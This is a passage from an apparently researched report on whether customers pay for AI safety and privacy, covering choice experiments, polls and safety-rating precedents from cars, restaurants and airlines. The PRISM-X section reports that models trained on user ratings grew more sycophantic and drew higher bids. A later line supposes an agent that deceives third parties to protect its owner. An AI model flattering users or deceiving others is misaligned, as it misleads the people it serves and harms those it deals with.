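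The result also has no price attached, so a person who would pay 50 cents a month counts the same as one who would pay $50. For comparison, about a quarter of the users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2026 survey had access to a paid subscription. Consultants' claims that people will pay more for "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI deserve very little weight unless the respondents saw a price and had a cheaper alternative.

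### Putting a price on harm to others

Studies of energy use come closest to measuring what people would pay for safety that protects the public. Most of the environmental damage from running an AI assistant falls on people other than its user, so a customer who pays more for an energy-efficient assistant is paying largely to benefit others.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022) reports a choice experiment with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants hardly cared about the energy efficiency of a personal AI assistant. They valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small increase in cost was enough to offset that preference.

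Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) summarises a similar experiment with 833 Japanese adults, in which energy use also affected choices less than performance did. Transparency about how the assistant makes decisions had the largest effect. Yet the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, describes transparency and environmental impact as "still secondary concerns for many consumers" and cost as a strong factor. Such rankings depend partly on the range of options researchers offer. If the most expensive assistant costs only slightly more than the cheapest, price will seem to matter little.

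In Japan, people who tend to think about long-term outcomes gave energy use more weight than others did. A company might find a niche among such customers, but it would need to know how many there are and how much more they would pay.

Energy is an imperfect stand-in for AI safety. One person's chatbot use does little damage to the climate, and someone who wants to help the climate can do so in many other ways. People may care much more about a safeguard against biological weapons, because it is meant to prevent a disaster that could kill them too.

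No published study appears to have measured what customers would pay for safeguards against misuse or loss of control. This is a serious gap, because these are the kinds of safety that the market would neglect, according to economic theory. Researchers could use an existing method, offering people one plan from a company that blocks help with biological weapons and a cheaper plan from a company that doesn't. A realistic price difference could be small, since a cost like that of Anthropic's classifiers, close to 5% on some models, would be at most about $1 on a $20 plan. The researchers would have to explain that the safeguard doesn't change the answers the customer gets, because otherwise some people would take it as a sign of better overall quality and pay for that.

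Demand for non-commercial AI may be easier to estimate. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered the design of a choice experiment with about 5,000 US adults. All participants choose among ChatGPT and Gemini plans, and half can also choose an assistant from the US government. The government's assistant is described either as the work of the U.S. Digital Service alone or as its work powered by Google and OpenAI. Price, performance and usage limits also vary at random, so the experiment could show whether people would pay more for an assistant because it is public or would want a discount. The registration contains no results.

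### Much stronger support for rules

People favour safety more clearly when the question is about policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

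Proposals that favoured safety won about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times the gap on either of the other two questions. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weaker in India. In China it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

A guarantee against human review had almost the same effect in Zou's experiment, at 11.6 points. That effect can be converted to dollars only because Zou also measured the effect of price. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals cost respondents nothing. If each had come with a tax or a higher subscription fee, the researchers could have divided the effect of the safety rules by the effect of the added cost to work out what the public would pay for rules that put safety first.

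Opinion polls produce more lopsided results. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards and 8% chose no regulation. The no-regulation option made users alone responsible for illegal activity, which may have put some people off. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though the question mentioned no specific mechanism and offered no competing policy.

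Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the only other choice was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of the voters wanted to ban it, but support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. Shoppers also choose between specific options, such as a safer plan and a cheaper one, and their answers to a general question about AI safety can't predict which they will choose.

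Some polls mention a tradeoff. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of US adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Both tradeoffs affect the country rather than the respondent's own budget, so a voter could accept them and still be unwilling to spend another $5 a month.

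### Voting for safety and buying the cheaper product

People might vote for the $3 safeguard described earlier but not buy it, because a vote binds everyone. The gap between voting and buying is enormous for very large risks.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, points out that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, though this is a calculation and not an amount people said they would pay. If 100 million subscribers could remove the risk by switching to more careful AI companies, and each switch removed an equal share, one switch would be worth a tenth of a cent to the subscriber who made it. It would be worth about $340,000 to the 340 million people in the United States combined. So a subscriber might gladly vote for a tax of several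 thousand dollars to remove the risk and still have no selfish reason to pay $1 more for a safer plan.

Shoppers may also know less than voters about what they are choosing. Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop* discusses an experiment in which people chose snacks and then voted on whether to ban those made with eggs from caged hens. About 80% of those who chose snacks with caged eggs then voted for the ban. They voted in groups of roughly five or fifty. If people supported the ban because it would affect more animals and people than a single purchase, support should have been higher in the larger groups.

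The researchers found little evidence of that, but some evidence that people lacked information when they shopped. This counts somewhat against the explanation based on group size, although fifty voters are far fewer than 100 million subscribers. It also fits Zou's finding that users who know a company's training policy do more to protect themselves. A clear label could turn some of the support for safety rules into sales if ignorance explains much of the gap, but it won't help much if the main cause is that one purchase makes almost no difference.

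The people who would vote for a cause but not pay for it may also be a minority. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, presented more than 3,500 people with social causes they could support with their own money, through government action, or both. When they had to choose between public and private action, most wanted a combination. *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association, estimates that 10–25% of Americans approve of public action for a cause but would not donate to it. The donations were hypothetical, however, and people tend to be more generous when they don't actually have to pay.

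## Experiments in which people pay with real money

A survey respondent can say that privacy is worth $11 a month without having to pay for it. Economists try to fix this by making participants' answers affect how much money they take home. The sums are small, usually less than a dollar, but exaggerating now costs participants money. Only a few of these experiments involve AI, and demand for protection appears stronger in them than in older experiments on privacy.

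### Making an honest bid the best one

The bidding method in *PRISM-X* comes from a 1964 paper by the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Buyers do best to bid the most they would actually pay, because the bid doesn't affect the price. In the method's standard form, a computer draws the price at random after the buyer has bid.

Suppose a privacy label is worth 12 coins to a buyer, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 coins.

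| Bid | Chance of buying | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 coins | 20% | 1.8 coins |
| 12 coins | 40% | 2.4 coins |
| 18 coins | 60% | 1.8 coins |
| 24 coins | 80% | 0 coins |

A buyer who bids 18, for example, has a 60% chance of getting the label and then pays 9 coins for it on average, a gain of 3. In general,

average gain = (value × bid − bid² ÷ 2) ÷ 30,

which is highest when the bid equals the value.

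The method removes the reason to lie, but its weakness is that small mistakes cost too little to make people think hard about their bids. A buyer who bids 15 coins instead of 12 loses 0.15 coins on average, which is 0.3 cents at 50 coins to the dollar.

People also misunderstand the bidding procedure. *PRISM-X* included two questions about how much an imaginary bidder would have to pay. Each correct answer was associated with bids about 50 cents lower, compared with an average bid of $2.96, so confusion may push bids up. Adjusting for this hardly changed the differences between participants' bids for different models, which makes those differences more trustworthy than the amounts. The stakes also weren't real. The researchers told participants that a successful bid would buy a subscription, and explained only afterwards that they couldn't supply any.

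### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each. The participants judged whether a skin blemish looked cancerous, whether a loan application deserved approval, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth ten pence.

For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Delegating was free, but participants who delegated gave up the chance to earn the coins unaided.

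In six groups of 50 people each, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Three of these groups saw no information about the systems, and the other three saw an accuracy score for each one. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real system can do well on standard tests and badly elsewhere. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

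The middle columns of the table give the chance of getting a correct answer from a system picked at random, first from all ten and then from those with high scores. The last column gives the measured effect of seeing the scores.

| Bad systems out of ten | Correct, picking from all ten | Correct, picking from high scorers | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
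| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 |

An extra 36.4 coins is a little more than one additional correct answer in ten. The 8.0 coins in the bottom row could be due to chance.

The scores did not lead people to delegate more, but they raised earnings because those who delegated chose better systems. The lack of extra delegation is most striking with six bad systems. In that case, a typical person would do better alone than by picking a system blindly, but better still by picking a high scorer, so the scores should have brought in new users. If real buyers behave the same way, a partly reliable label would help careful developers take sales from careless ones without making the market bigger.

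People delegated less when there were more bad systems, but not by enough. Across the groups with and without scores, they delegated 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. A person who is right 55% of the time and sees no scores should always delegate with three bad systems and never with six or nine. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. They guessed too high when bad systems were rare and too low when bad systems were common.

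That counts against the hope that customers will discipline AI companies by watching for accidents and switching. But the experiment made switching harder than usual, because the researchers replaced the ten systems after each decision. Nobody could find a good system and stay with it, and no developer could build a reputation.

Surprisingly, people who knew exactly which system was good delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, although it was right 90% of the time. They earned an average of 147 fewer coins than they would have by delegating everything, a loss of nearly a fifth. They still earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions than people who faced nine bad systems without any information. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the group had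 only 30 people. But the result suggests that a developer could prove beyond doubt that its product is good and still fail to win over many customers.

The experiment tests only how buyers respond. Prices were fixed and sellers could neither enter nor leave the market, so it doesn't test whether bad systems drive out good ones, as bad used cars do in Akerlof's argument. The bad systems were also inaccurate rather than unsafe. Erlei and colleagues point out that safety is harder to express as a score, and that users might underestimate the risks even with full information.

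### Bidding for a guarantee against leaks

Three of the same researchers worked on *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, an experiment with 610 people in an imitation online shop. Participants could take a standard basket worth 20 coins, or submit some personal data and get an AI-personalised basket worth 35. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge them 130 coins instead of 100 for a product worth 150, a loss of 30 coins, or 60 cents.

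Half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. The others knew only that it was somewhere between 10% and 50%. The researchers also divided each half into three groups:

- The first risked a leak of demographic data, namely their gender, age and income range.
- The second risked a leak of data on their preferences, such as their attitude to risk.
- The third faced no leak, but a lottery that could impose the same 30-coin loss with the same probability.

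People in the lottery group also had to submit their data to get the better basket. If they chose it more often than the others, the difference would reflect dislike of the leak itself rather than of losing money or sharing data.

| What could go wrong | Chose AI when the chance was 30% | Chose AI when the chance was 10–50% |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
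| Leak of demographic data | About 50% | 34% |

When the risk was known, the threat of a leak put off no more people than the lottery did. After subtracting the expected loss of 9 coins, the AI basket was worth 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard basket. Half of the participants still turned it down, probably because they disliked taking risks.

When the risk was unknown, the threat of a leak did put people off. The effect is clear for demographic data but only just statistically significant for preference data. The researchers think vague risks may make people pessimistic. Someone who assumes the worst, a 50% risk, expects 20 coins from either basket, so even a slight dislike of leaks can decide the choice.

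A company could therefore gain customers by publishing a credible estimate of its risk, without making its product any safer. If the share of people who choose the AI rose from 34% to 50%, the company would have about 47% more customers. But participants knew that the 30% figure was true, and a real company would have to persuade people to believe its estimate.

Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. (The lottery group bid to avoid the lottery.) In theory, nobody should bid more than 15, because the AI basket is worth only 15 coins more than the standard one, which carries no risk. People who would refuse the AI without the label should bid exactly 15, while those who would use it anyway should bid less, because the label saves them only the expected loss (9 coins at a 30% risk) and any distress a leak would cause.

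| Average bid | People who had used the AI | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk | 17.3 coins | 13.2 coins |
| Unknown risk | 18.3 coins | 14.0 coins |
| Both together | 17.7 coins | 13.6 coins |

Users of the AI bid 17.7 coins, or 35 cents, for the label, which is more than it could be worth to them in money. Non-users bid slightly less than the benchmark, and the overall average was close to 15 coins. The theory had predicted that non-users would bid more than users. The researchers conclude that people are willing to pay for transparency.

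The bids are weaker evidence than they look. The benchmark of 15 is also the middle of the bidding scale, so people who chose the middle because they had no idea what to bid would seem to have calculated perfectly. Overbidding also cost little, since somebody who values the label at 15 coins loses a quarter of a cent on average by bidding 17.7.

People threatened with a leak made about the same bids as people in the lottery, who were threatened with a surcharge that had nothing to do with privacy. So the bids show that people will pay to avoid losing money, but not that they will pay extra for privacy.

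Demand for privacy rose somewhat after a leak. The researchers told participants whether their data had leaked and let them change their bids. Victims raised theirs by 3.65 coins if preference data had leaked and by 2.86 if demographic data had, while people who had lost the lottery lowered theirs by 0.23. Three coins is six cents, but that is a large increase for a label worth at most 15 coins. Companies that sell protection may see demand rise after an incident.

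The label also seemed to encourage use of the AI. In the second round, 80% of people who had bought the label chose the AI, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Some of this gap must exist because people who were keen to use the AI bid more and so won the label more often.

### Shoppers who took the discount

Earlier experiments gave little evidence that people would pay for privacy. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two invented branches of a real online retailer. Both branches asked for a name, postal address and email address. One also asked for the customer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for the year of birth and a favourite colour. Students who bought a DVD received it, and paid with their own money after a €7 subsidy.

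When the more intrusive branch charged €1 less, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When the prices were equal, 15 buyers chose the intrusive branch and 17 chose the less intrusive one, so buyers showed no clear preference for privacy even when it cost nothing extra. Yet 75% of all participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection.

The buyers weren't simply indifferent. When prices were equal, eight of the 15 who chose the intrusive branch said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and all 13 who gave a clear rating of its privacy policy were dissatisfied. They don't seem to have lied to protect themselves either, since all but one of the participants entered a plausible income. Beresford and colleagues conclude that either the stated dissatisfaction is no evidence of what people want, or the choices don't reveal their preferences.

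The result at equal prices comes from only 32 purchases, too few to rule out that as many as two thirds of such shoppers would choose the more private branch. The result with the discount is much harder to dismiss.

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, reach a similar conclusion on a larger scale. They built their experiment into the release of digital wallets, software for holding digital currency, to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for small incentives or convenience. Even the random order in which the wallets appeared affected which one students adopted, and their choices often conflicted with what they had said about privacy.

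Reassuring but irrelevant information had a similar effect to the incentives, so a company might win customers more cheaply with soothing language than with real protection. Telling students more about the privacy tradeoffs did not make them any more likely to act on their stated preferences. This counts against Zou's suggestion that users fail to protect themselves mainly because they don't know enough.

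### Why the label attracted bids

The experiments disagree less than they appear to. Users of the AI bid about 35 cents for the label, whereas the DVD shoppers had to give up a €1 discount for more privacy. Someone who values privacy at 35 cents would take the discount too. A company might therefore find buyers for a safeguard that costs 20 cents per customer, but not for one that costs €1. However, the difference in price can't explain why the more private branch did no better when both branches charged the same.

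*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* offers some reasons why its participants were more willing to pay than those in earlier studies. Its label removed the risk completely, and participants had no reason to doubt it. Real labels are less reliable, and other researchers have found that Apple's privacy labels for apps don't always match the apps' policies. The loss from a leak in the experiment was also immediate and easy to calculate. Outside the laboratory, a leak may do its damage years later or never, and the victim may not be able to trace the damage to the company.

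The most important difference is probably the stakes. Participants in the imitation shop lost 60 cents if there was a leak. Revealing their income to the DVD shop had no visible financial cost for shoppers, so they were choosing whether to pay for privacy itself. Bids for the privacy label were no higher than bids to avoid an ordinary surcharge, so both sets of results are consistent with people insuring themselves against losses but putting little value on privacy beyond that.

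The laboratory can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the DVD study were also invited "to the lab", as one of its researchers writes on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog. But the experiments differed in how much attention they drew to protection. Bidders for the label had a screen devoted to it and nothing else to decide at that point, while the DVD shoppers saw the questions about income and favourite colour on an order form as they were choosing a film.

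A 2007 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University provides some direct evidence that attention matters. Janice Tsai and colleagues added prominent, coloured privacy ratings to a product search engine, and shoppers then paid about 60 cents more to buy from a privacy-friendly retailer. The MIT students who received more information still acted against their stated preferences, so a paragraph of explanation may not be enough. A rating beside the price lets people compare products at a glance.

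For AI companies, this suggests that safety sells best when customers can see it as they choose a product and when it prevents a loss they can put a number on. A guarantee to reimburse business customers for a chatbot's mistakes fits that description fairly well, while a promise to handle conversations responsibly does not.

### Paying more for a flattering assistant

Customers may also reward qualities that are bad for them. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models without knowing which was which, and then bid up to $10 for a week's access to each. The first was a standard model. The second was a version of it trained on the participant's own ratings of earlier AI answers, and the third was a version trained on ratings pooled from many people. The fourth received a written description of the participant instead of extra training.

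People bid 43 cents more for the version trained on their own ratings than for the standard model, and 33 cents more for the one trained on pooled ratings. They bid 22 cents less than for the standard model for the one that worked from a description. Almost a fifth of all bids were zero.

The two versions trained on ratings also wrote longer answers, flattered users more and behaved more like a friend. Another AI model scored the conversations for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and rated these versions about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers warn that users reward such behaviour in a short test although it may harm them in the long run. This fits the earlier finding that models trained to sound warm make more errors.

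Flattery explains only part of the models' appeal. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, while each extra point for specific, concrete answers was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher. Multiplying these figures by how much the models differed on each trait suggests that extra flattery added about one point to the ratings and extra specificity about two. The researchers did not vary the traits separately, so these are correlations. They also concern ratings rather than bids, though participants gave their highest rating and highest bid to the same model 72% of the time.

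A company that trains its assistant to disagree with users when they are wrong may therefore lose some users to a more agreeable competitor. Unlike people who don't know about privacy policies, these customers have tried both products and prefer the agreeable one, though it may do them more harm.

### Paying to protect a stranger

None of these experiments tests whether people will pay to protect strangers. Participants chose AI systems to increase their own earnings, bid to avoid their own losses, and decided what to do with their own data. The MIT experiment comes closest, because students could also protect their friends' privacy, but small incentives sharply reduced the share who did. People presumably care more about their friends than about strangers, so this is a discouraging sign for demand for safety measures that protect the public. But the harm was minor compared with an epidemic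 or a cyberattack, and people may be more generous when the danger is greater.

A small change to the label experiment would test this directly. A leak could take the 30 coins from another, anonymous participant, and the bidder could pay for the label that prevents it. With a 30% risk of a leak, the label would save the stranger 9 coins on average. Bidders who count a stranger's loss as a quarter of their own, as in the earlier example of the $3 safeguard, would offer 2.25 coins, and those who care only about themselves would offer nothing.

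Even that test would probably overstate what people would pay in a real market. The bidder would be the only person who could protect one particular stranger, whereas a subscriber who pays for a safeguard against biological weapons reduces a risk to billions of people by an amount too small to notice.

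## What other industries show about selling safety

Carmakers, restaurants and airlines have decades of experience with customers who could pay for safety, with far more at stake than the few cents bid in a laboratory experiment. In these industries, safety can sell very well, but mostly when it protects the person paying.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford launched its new models with an advertising campaign built partly on safety, which no carmaker had tried on that scale. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash were standard. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, outsold Ford that season, and Ford dropped the safety theme within months. *1956 Ford Ad*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford museum, says many in the industry concluded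 that "safety doesn't sell."

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reviewed the sales figures and concluded the opposite. The table compares Ford's safety options with other options in their first year on sale.

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
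| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The range for belts comes from two figures in Ronan's study, 11.2% and Ford's own "one of every seven". Both may understate demand, because Ford ran short of buckles. Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month.

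These were real purchases, but Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost and set aside a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget for safety, about $5 for every Ford sold. The orders show that many people wanted protection at a subsidised price, but not that Ford made money by providing it. At least 86% of buyers still went without belts.

The campaign doesn't seem to have hurt sales of the cars themselves. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with 200,000 more sales than they had expected in a bad year. But nobody knows what Ford's share would have been without the campaign, so the conclusion that safety didn't hurt sales is better supported than Ronan's claim that "safety does indeed sell".

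Seat belts also had a lemons problem. The number of belt manufacturers rose from about eight to 125 once carmakers began offering belts, and buyers couldn't judge a belt's strength by looking at it. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a nonprofit product tester, put 39 brands through crash-force tests, and 26 failed, including some that carmakers offered as options on their own cars.

### Crash-test ratings

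Car buyers can now check safety ratings from groups such as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit founded by insurers. The IIHS has run crash tests since 1995 and gives the best performers a "Top Safety Pick" award.

Cars that win a safety award may also be better in other ways, so higher sales alone would be weak evidence that the award raised demand. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) addresses this by using changes in the award's requirements, which meant that a car with the same test results might win one year and miss out the next. In Texas sales data from 2014 to 2019, the award raised demand for a model by about 11%, enough to lift a typical market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. Some of that increase comes from manufacturers and dealers advertising the award.

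Dealers have reported bigger jumps. In the *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41% from the week before a good result in 2012 to the week after. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* gives a 14% rise for the Subaru Forester. A one-week jump may fade, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings matter, so Duong and Scott's figure deserves more trust. However, it measures extra sales rather than a higher price, since manufacturers publish their list prices before IIHS announces the awards.

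Ratings also change how companies design cars. According to *IIHS New Top Safety Pick + & Top Safety Pick Awards Requirements* (2026), more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far passed a demanding new test of crash-prevention systems, up from just over 70% of 2025 models. More than a dozen winners of the top award start below $30,000, so top ratings aren't limited to luxury cars.

Safety ratings stop giving manufacturers a reason to improve once everybody passes. *Vehicle Safety*, a 2005 review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the government's crash ratings had led manufacturers to build safer cars, but that scores had since risen so high that they differed little. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) explains that a pass mark encourages a manufacturer just below the line to improve but gives one above it no reason to go further. It also hides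 differences in safety from buyers. In the paper's simulations, replacing safety badges with a precise score led people to choose safer cars and cut deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States, assuming manufacturers didn't respond by doing less to make their cars safe.

### Letters in restaurant windows

In January 1998, after a television station filmed filthy kitchens with hidden cameras, Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant a card with its hygiene grade. An A meant 90 points or more out of 100, a B meant 80–89 and a C meant 70–79. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, and others left the choice to the owner.

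Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the hygiene inspections to tax records of each restaurant's revenue. Before the grade cards were introduced, a change in hygiene score had no effect on revenue. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised the revenue of A-grade restaurants by 5.7%, nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. B-grade restaurants gained 0.7% and C-grade restaurants lost about 1%. Diners evidently already cared about hygiene but couldn't act on it until they could see the grades.

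Hygiene scores also rose, by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. It is less clear whether the food became safer. Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, which policymakers in many other places later cited. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California a few years earlier and was already subsiding. The same method showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

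Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall holds up when compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The latter comparison matters most because the outbreak was in Southern California.

This greatly weakens the evidence that grades make the food safer, including the evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could cost a restaurant money, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to show that kitchens really were cleaner. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue results, so the evidence that grades influence customers still stands.

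### Customers barely pay more to avoid a worse harm

Grades help customers find the safer product, but customers may not distinguish a small danger from a large one. *Study: Consumers Will Pay for Safer Food* (Andrews, 2011) describes a survey in which Harvard health economists asked 2,858 US adults how much extra they would pay for chicken, ground beef or deli meat with a lower risk of food poisoning. They would pay about 45 cents to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mild one-day illness, which works out to $4,500 per case avoided.

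People valued avoiding a seven-day hospital stay with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death at only $6,500. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding that chance of death alone should be worth $10,000.

If AI customers think the same way, companies will focus on the wrong risks. Suppose a company can afford to remove either a 2 in 10,000 chance of a minor harm or a 1 in 10,000 chance of a grave one. Based on the food survey's values, customers would pay 90 cents to remove the first and 65 cents to remove the second. The survey's payments were hypothetical, but nothing suggests that people judge probabilities better when they spend real money.

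### Safety for the buyer, danger for everyone else

Some products, such as heavy cars, protect the buyer but endanger others. In Duong and Scott's data on two-car collisions, an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31% of the average risk. Each driver who buys a heavier car for protection gives other drivers a reason to do the same.

Crash ratings deliberately leave out weight, because the frontal tests simulate a collision between two equally heavy cars. Duong and Scott estimate that if ratings gave credit for weight, buyers would respond to each 100-pound increase in the average car's weight by choosing a car 7 pounds heavier. Giving buyers this more accurate information would make the roads more dangerous, with traffic deaths from the new, heavier cars immediately causing up to $215 million in harm. An AI rating could have the same flaw if it counted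 only the customer's losses, since it would reward an agent that protects its owner's money by deceiving the people it deals with.

Internet-connected devices show how weak demand for safety can be when failures mostly harm people other than the buyer. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, many of them still using factory passwords, and used them to flood other computers with traffic, which took down major websites. Most owners could keep using their cameras and had little reason to pay for more secure ones. The United Kingdom has since banned default passwords that are shared between devices or easy to guess.

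People will pay something for safety they share with others. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,667 people in Sweden about eight ways to make walking and cycling safer. Some were private products, and others were public measures funded by a tax on everyone. The table shows the average amount, in Swedish kronor, that people would pay per month to halve the risk of an accident. A krona was worth about 11 US cents at the time.

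| Type of protection | Private purchase | Public measure |
|---|---|---|
| Against slipping | 18.4 (studded tyres or shoes) | 11.8 (treated paths) |
| Lighting | 18.8 (lights on bicycle, helmet or clothes) | 12.9 (lit paths) |
| Phone app that warns nearby cars | 7.9 | 10.8 |

Separate lanes for cyclists and pedestrians (13.0) and warning sensors at junctions (12.3) were available only as public measures.

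For the familiar measures, people would pay about 50% more for private protection than for public protection. The amounts they would pay for public protection are still substantial, but they aren't donations to strangers, because a lit path also protects the taxpayer who walks on it. Like support for safety rules, these amounts aren't evidence of a market.

The pattern reversed for the app. More than half of respondents would pay nothing for the private version, compared with 38% for the public one. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that people trust an app more when it comes from the authorities. That is tentative, because the difference disappeared when they excluded people who seemed to be answering zero in protest. Still, the app is the closest of these measures to an AI safeguard, because it is new, technical and hard to check, and respondents would pay the least for it in both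 versions.

The size of the risk reduction also made little difference to the amounts. Half of the respondents considered a 10% cut in risk and the other half a 50% cut, and both groups offered about the same. They may have been valuing the bicycle lights themselves rather than a particular reduction in accidents.

### Why airlines don't compete on safety

Airlines almost never advertise that they are safer than their rivals. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

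Suppose an airline carries 20 of every 100 travellers and advertises its safety record. The advertisement wins it two travellers from its rivals, but the reminder of danger puts 10% of all travellers off flying. The airline ends up with 19.8 travellers, and its rivals fall from 80 to 70.2. If the advertisement puts off only 5%, the airline gains slightly, to 20.9, but its rivals still fall to 74.1. Rivals therefore have a strong interest in discouraging safety advertising, even when it would benefit the airline that runs it.

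GM was in the rivals' position in 1956. It had half of the US car market, so it would have borne about half of any general fall in sales. Ronan cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to end its campaign because talk of crashes was bad for the whole industry.

Gioino argues that Amodei is making a mistake that airlines learned to avoid. In her view, associating Anthropic with safety implies that AI in general is unsafe, and the public hears the warning more clearly than the reassurance. She cites Pan Am, which advertised its security in the 1980s amid threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

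Her evidence for the AI case is thin. The polls she cites show widespread distrust of AI, but not that warnings from AI companies caused it. One of them found that more Americans are using AI even though more than three quarters trust it only rarely or sometimes, whereas the airlines feared that worried customers would stay at home. She also reports Amodei's view that the emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers, who may matter more to Anthropic's revenue than the general public does.

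Amodei blames a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. He thinks people would dismiss an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer, but that "actually curing cancer" will work (Fortune, 2026). Others think talk of danger is good for business. In Fortune's *As AI giants warn of existential risk* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says the largest AI companies can hold back smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors.

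The airline comparison also leaves out regulation. Airlines can stay silent about safety today because passengers assume that regulators wouldn't let a dangerous plane take off. Customers have no comparable reason to assume that every AI model on the market is safe, so they can't tell a careful AI company that says nothing about safety from a careless one.

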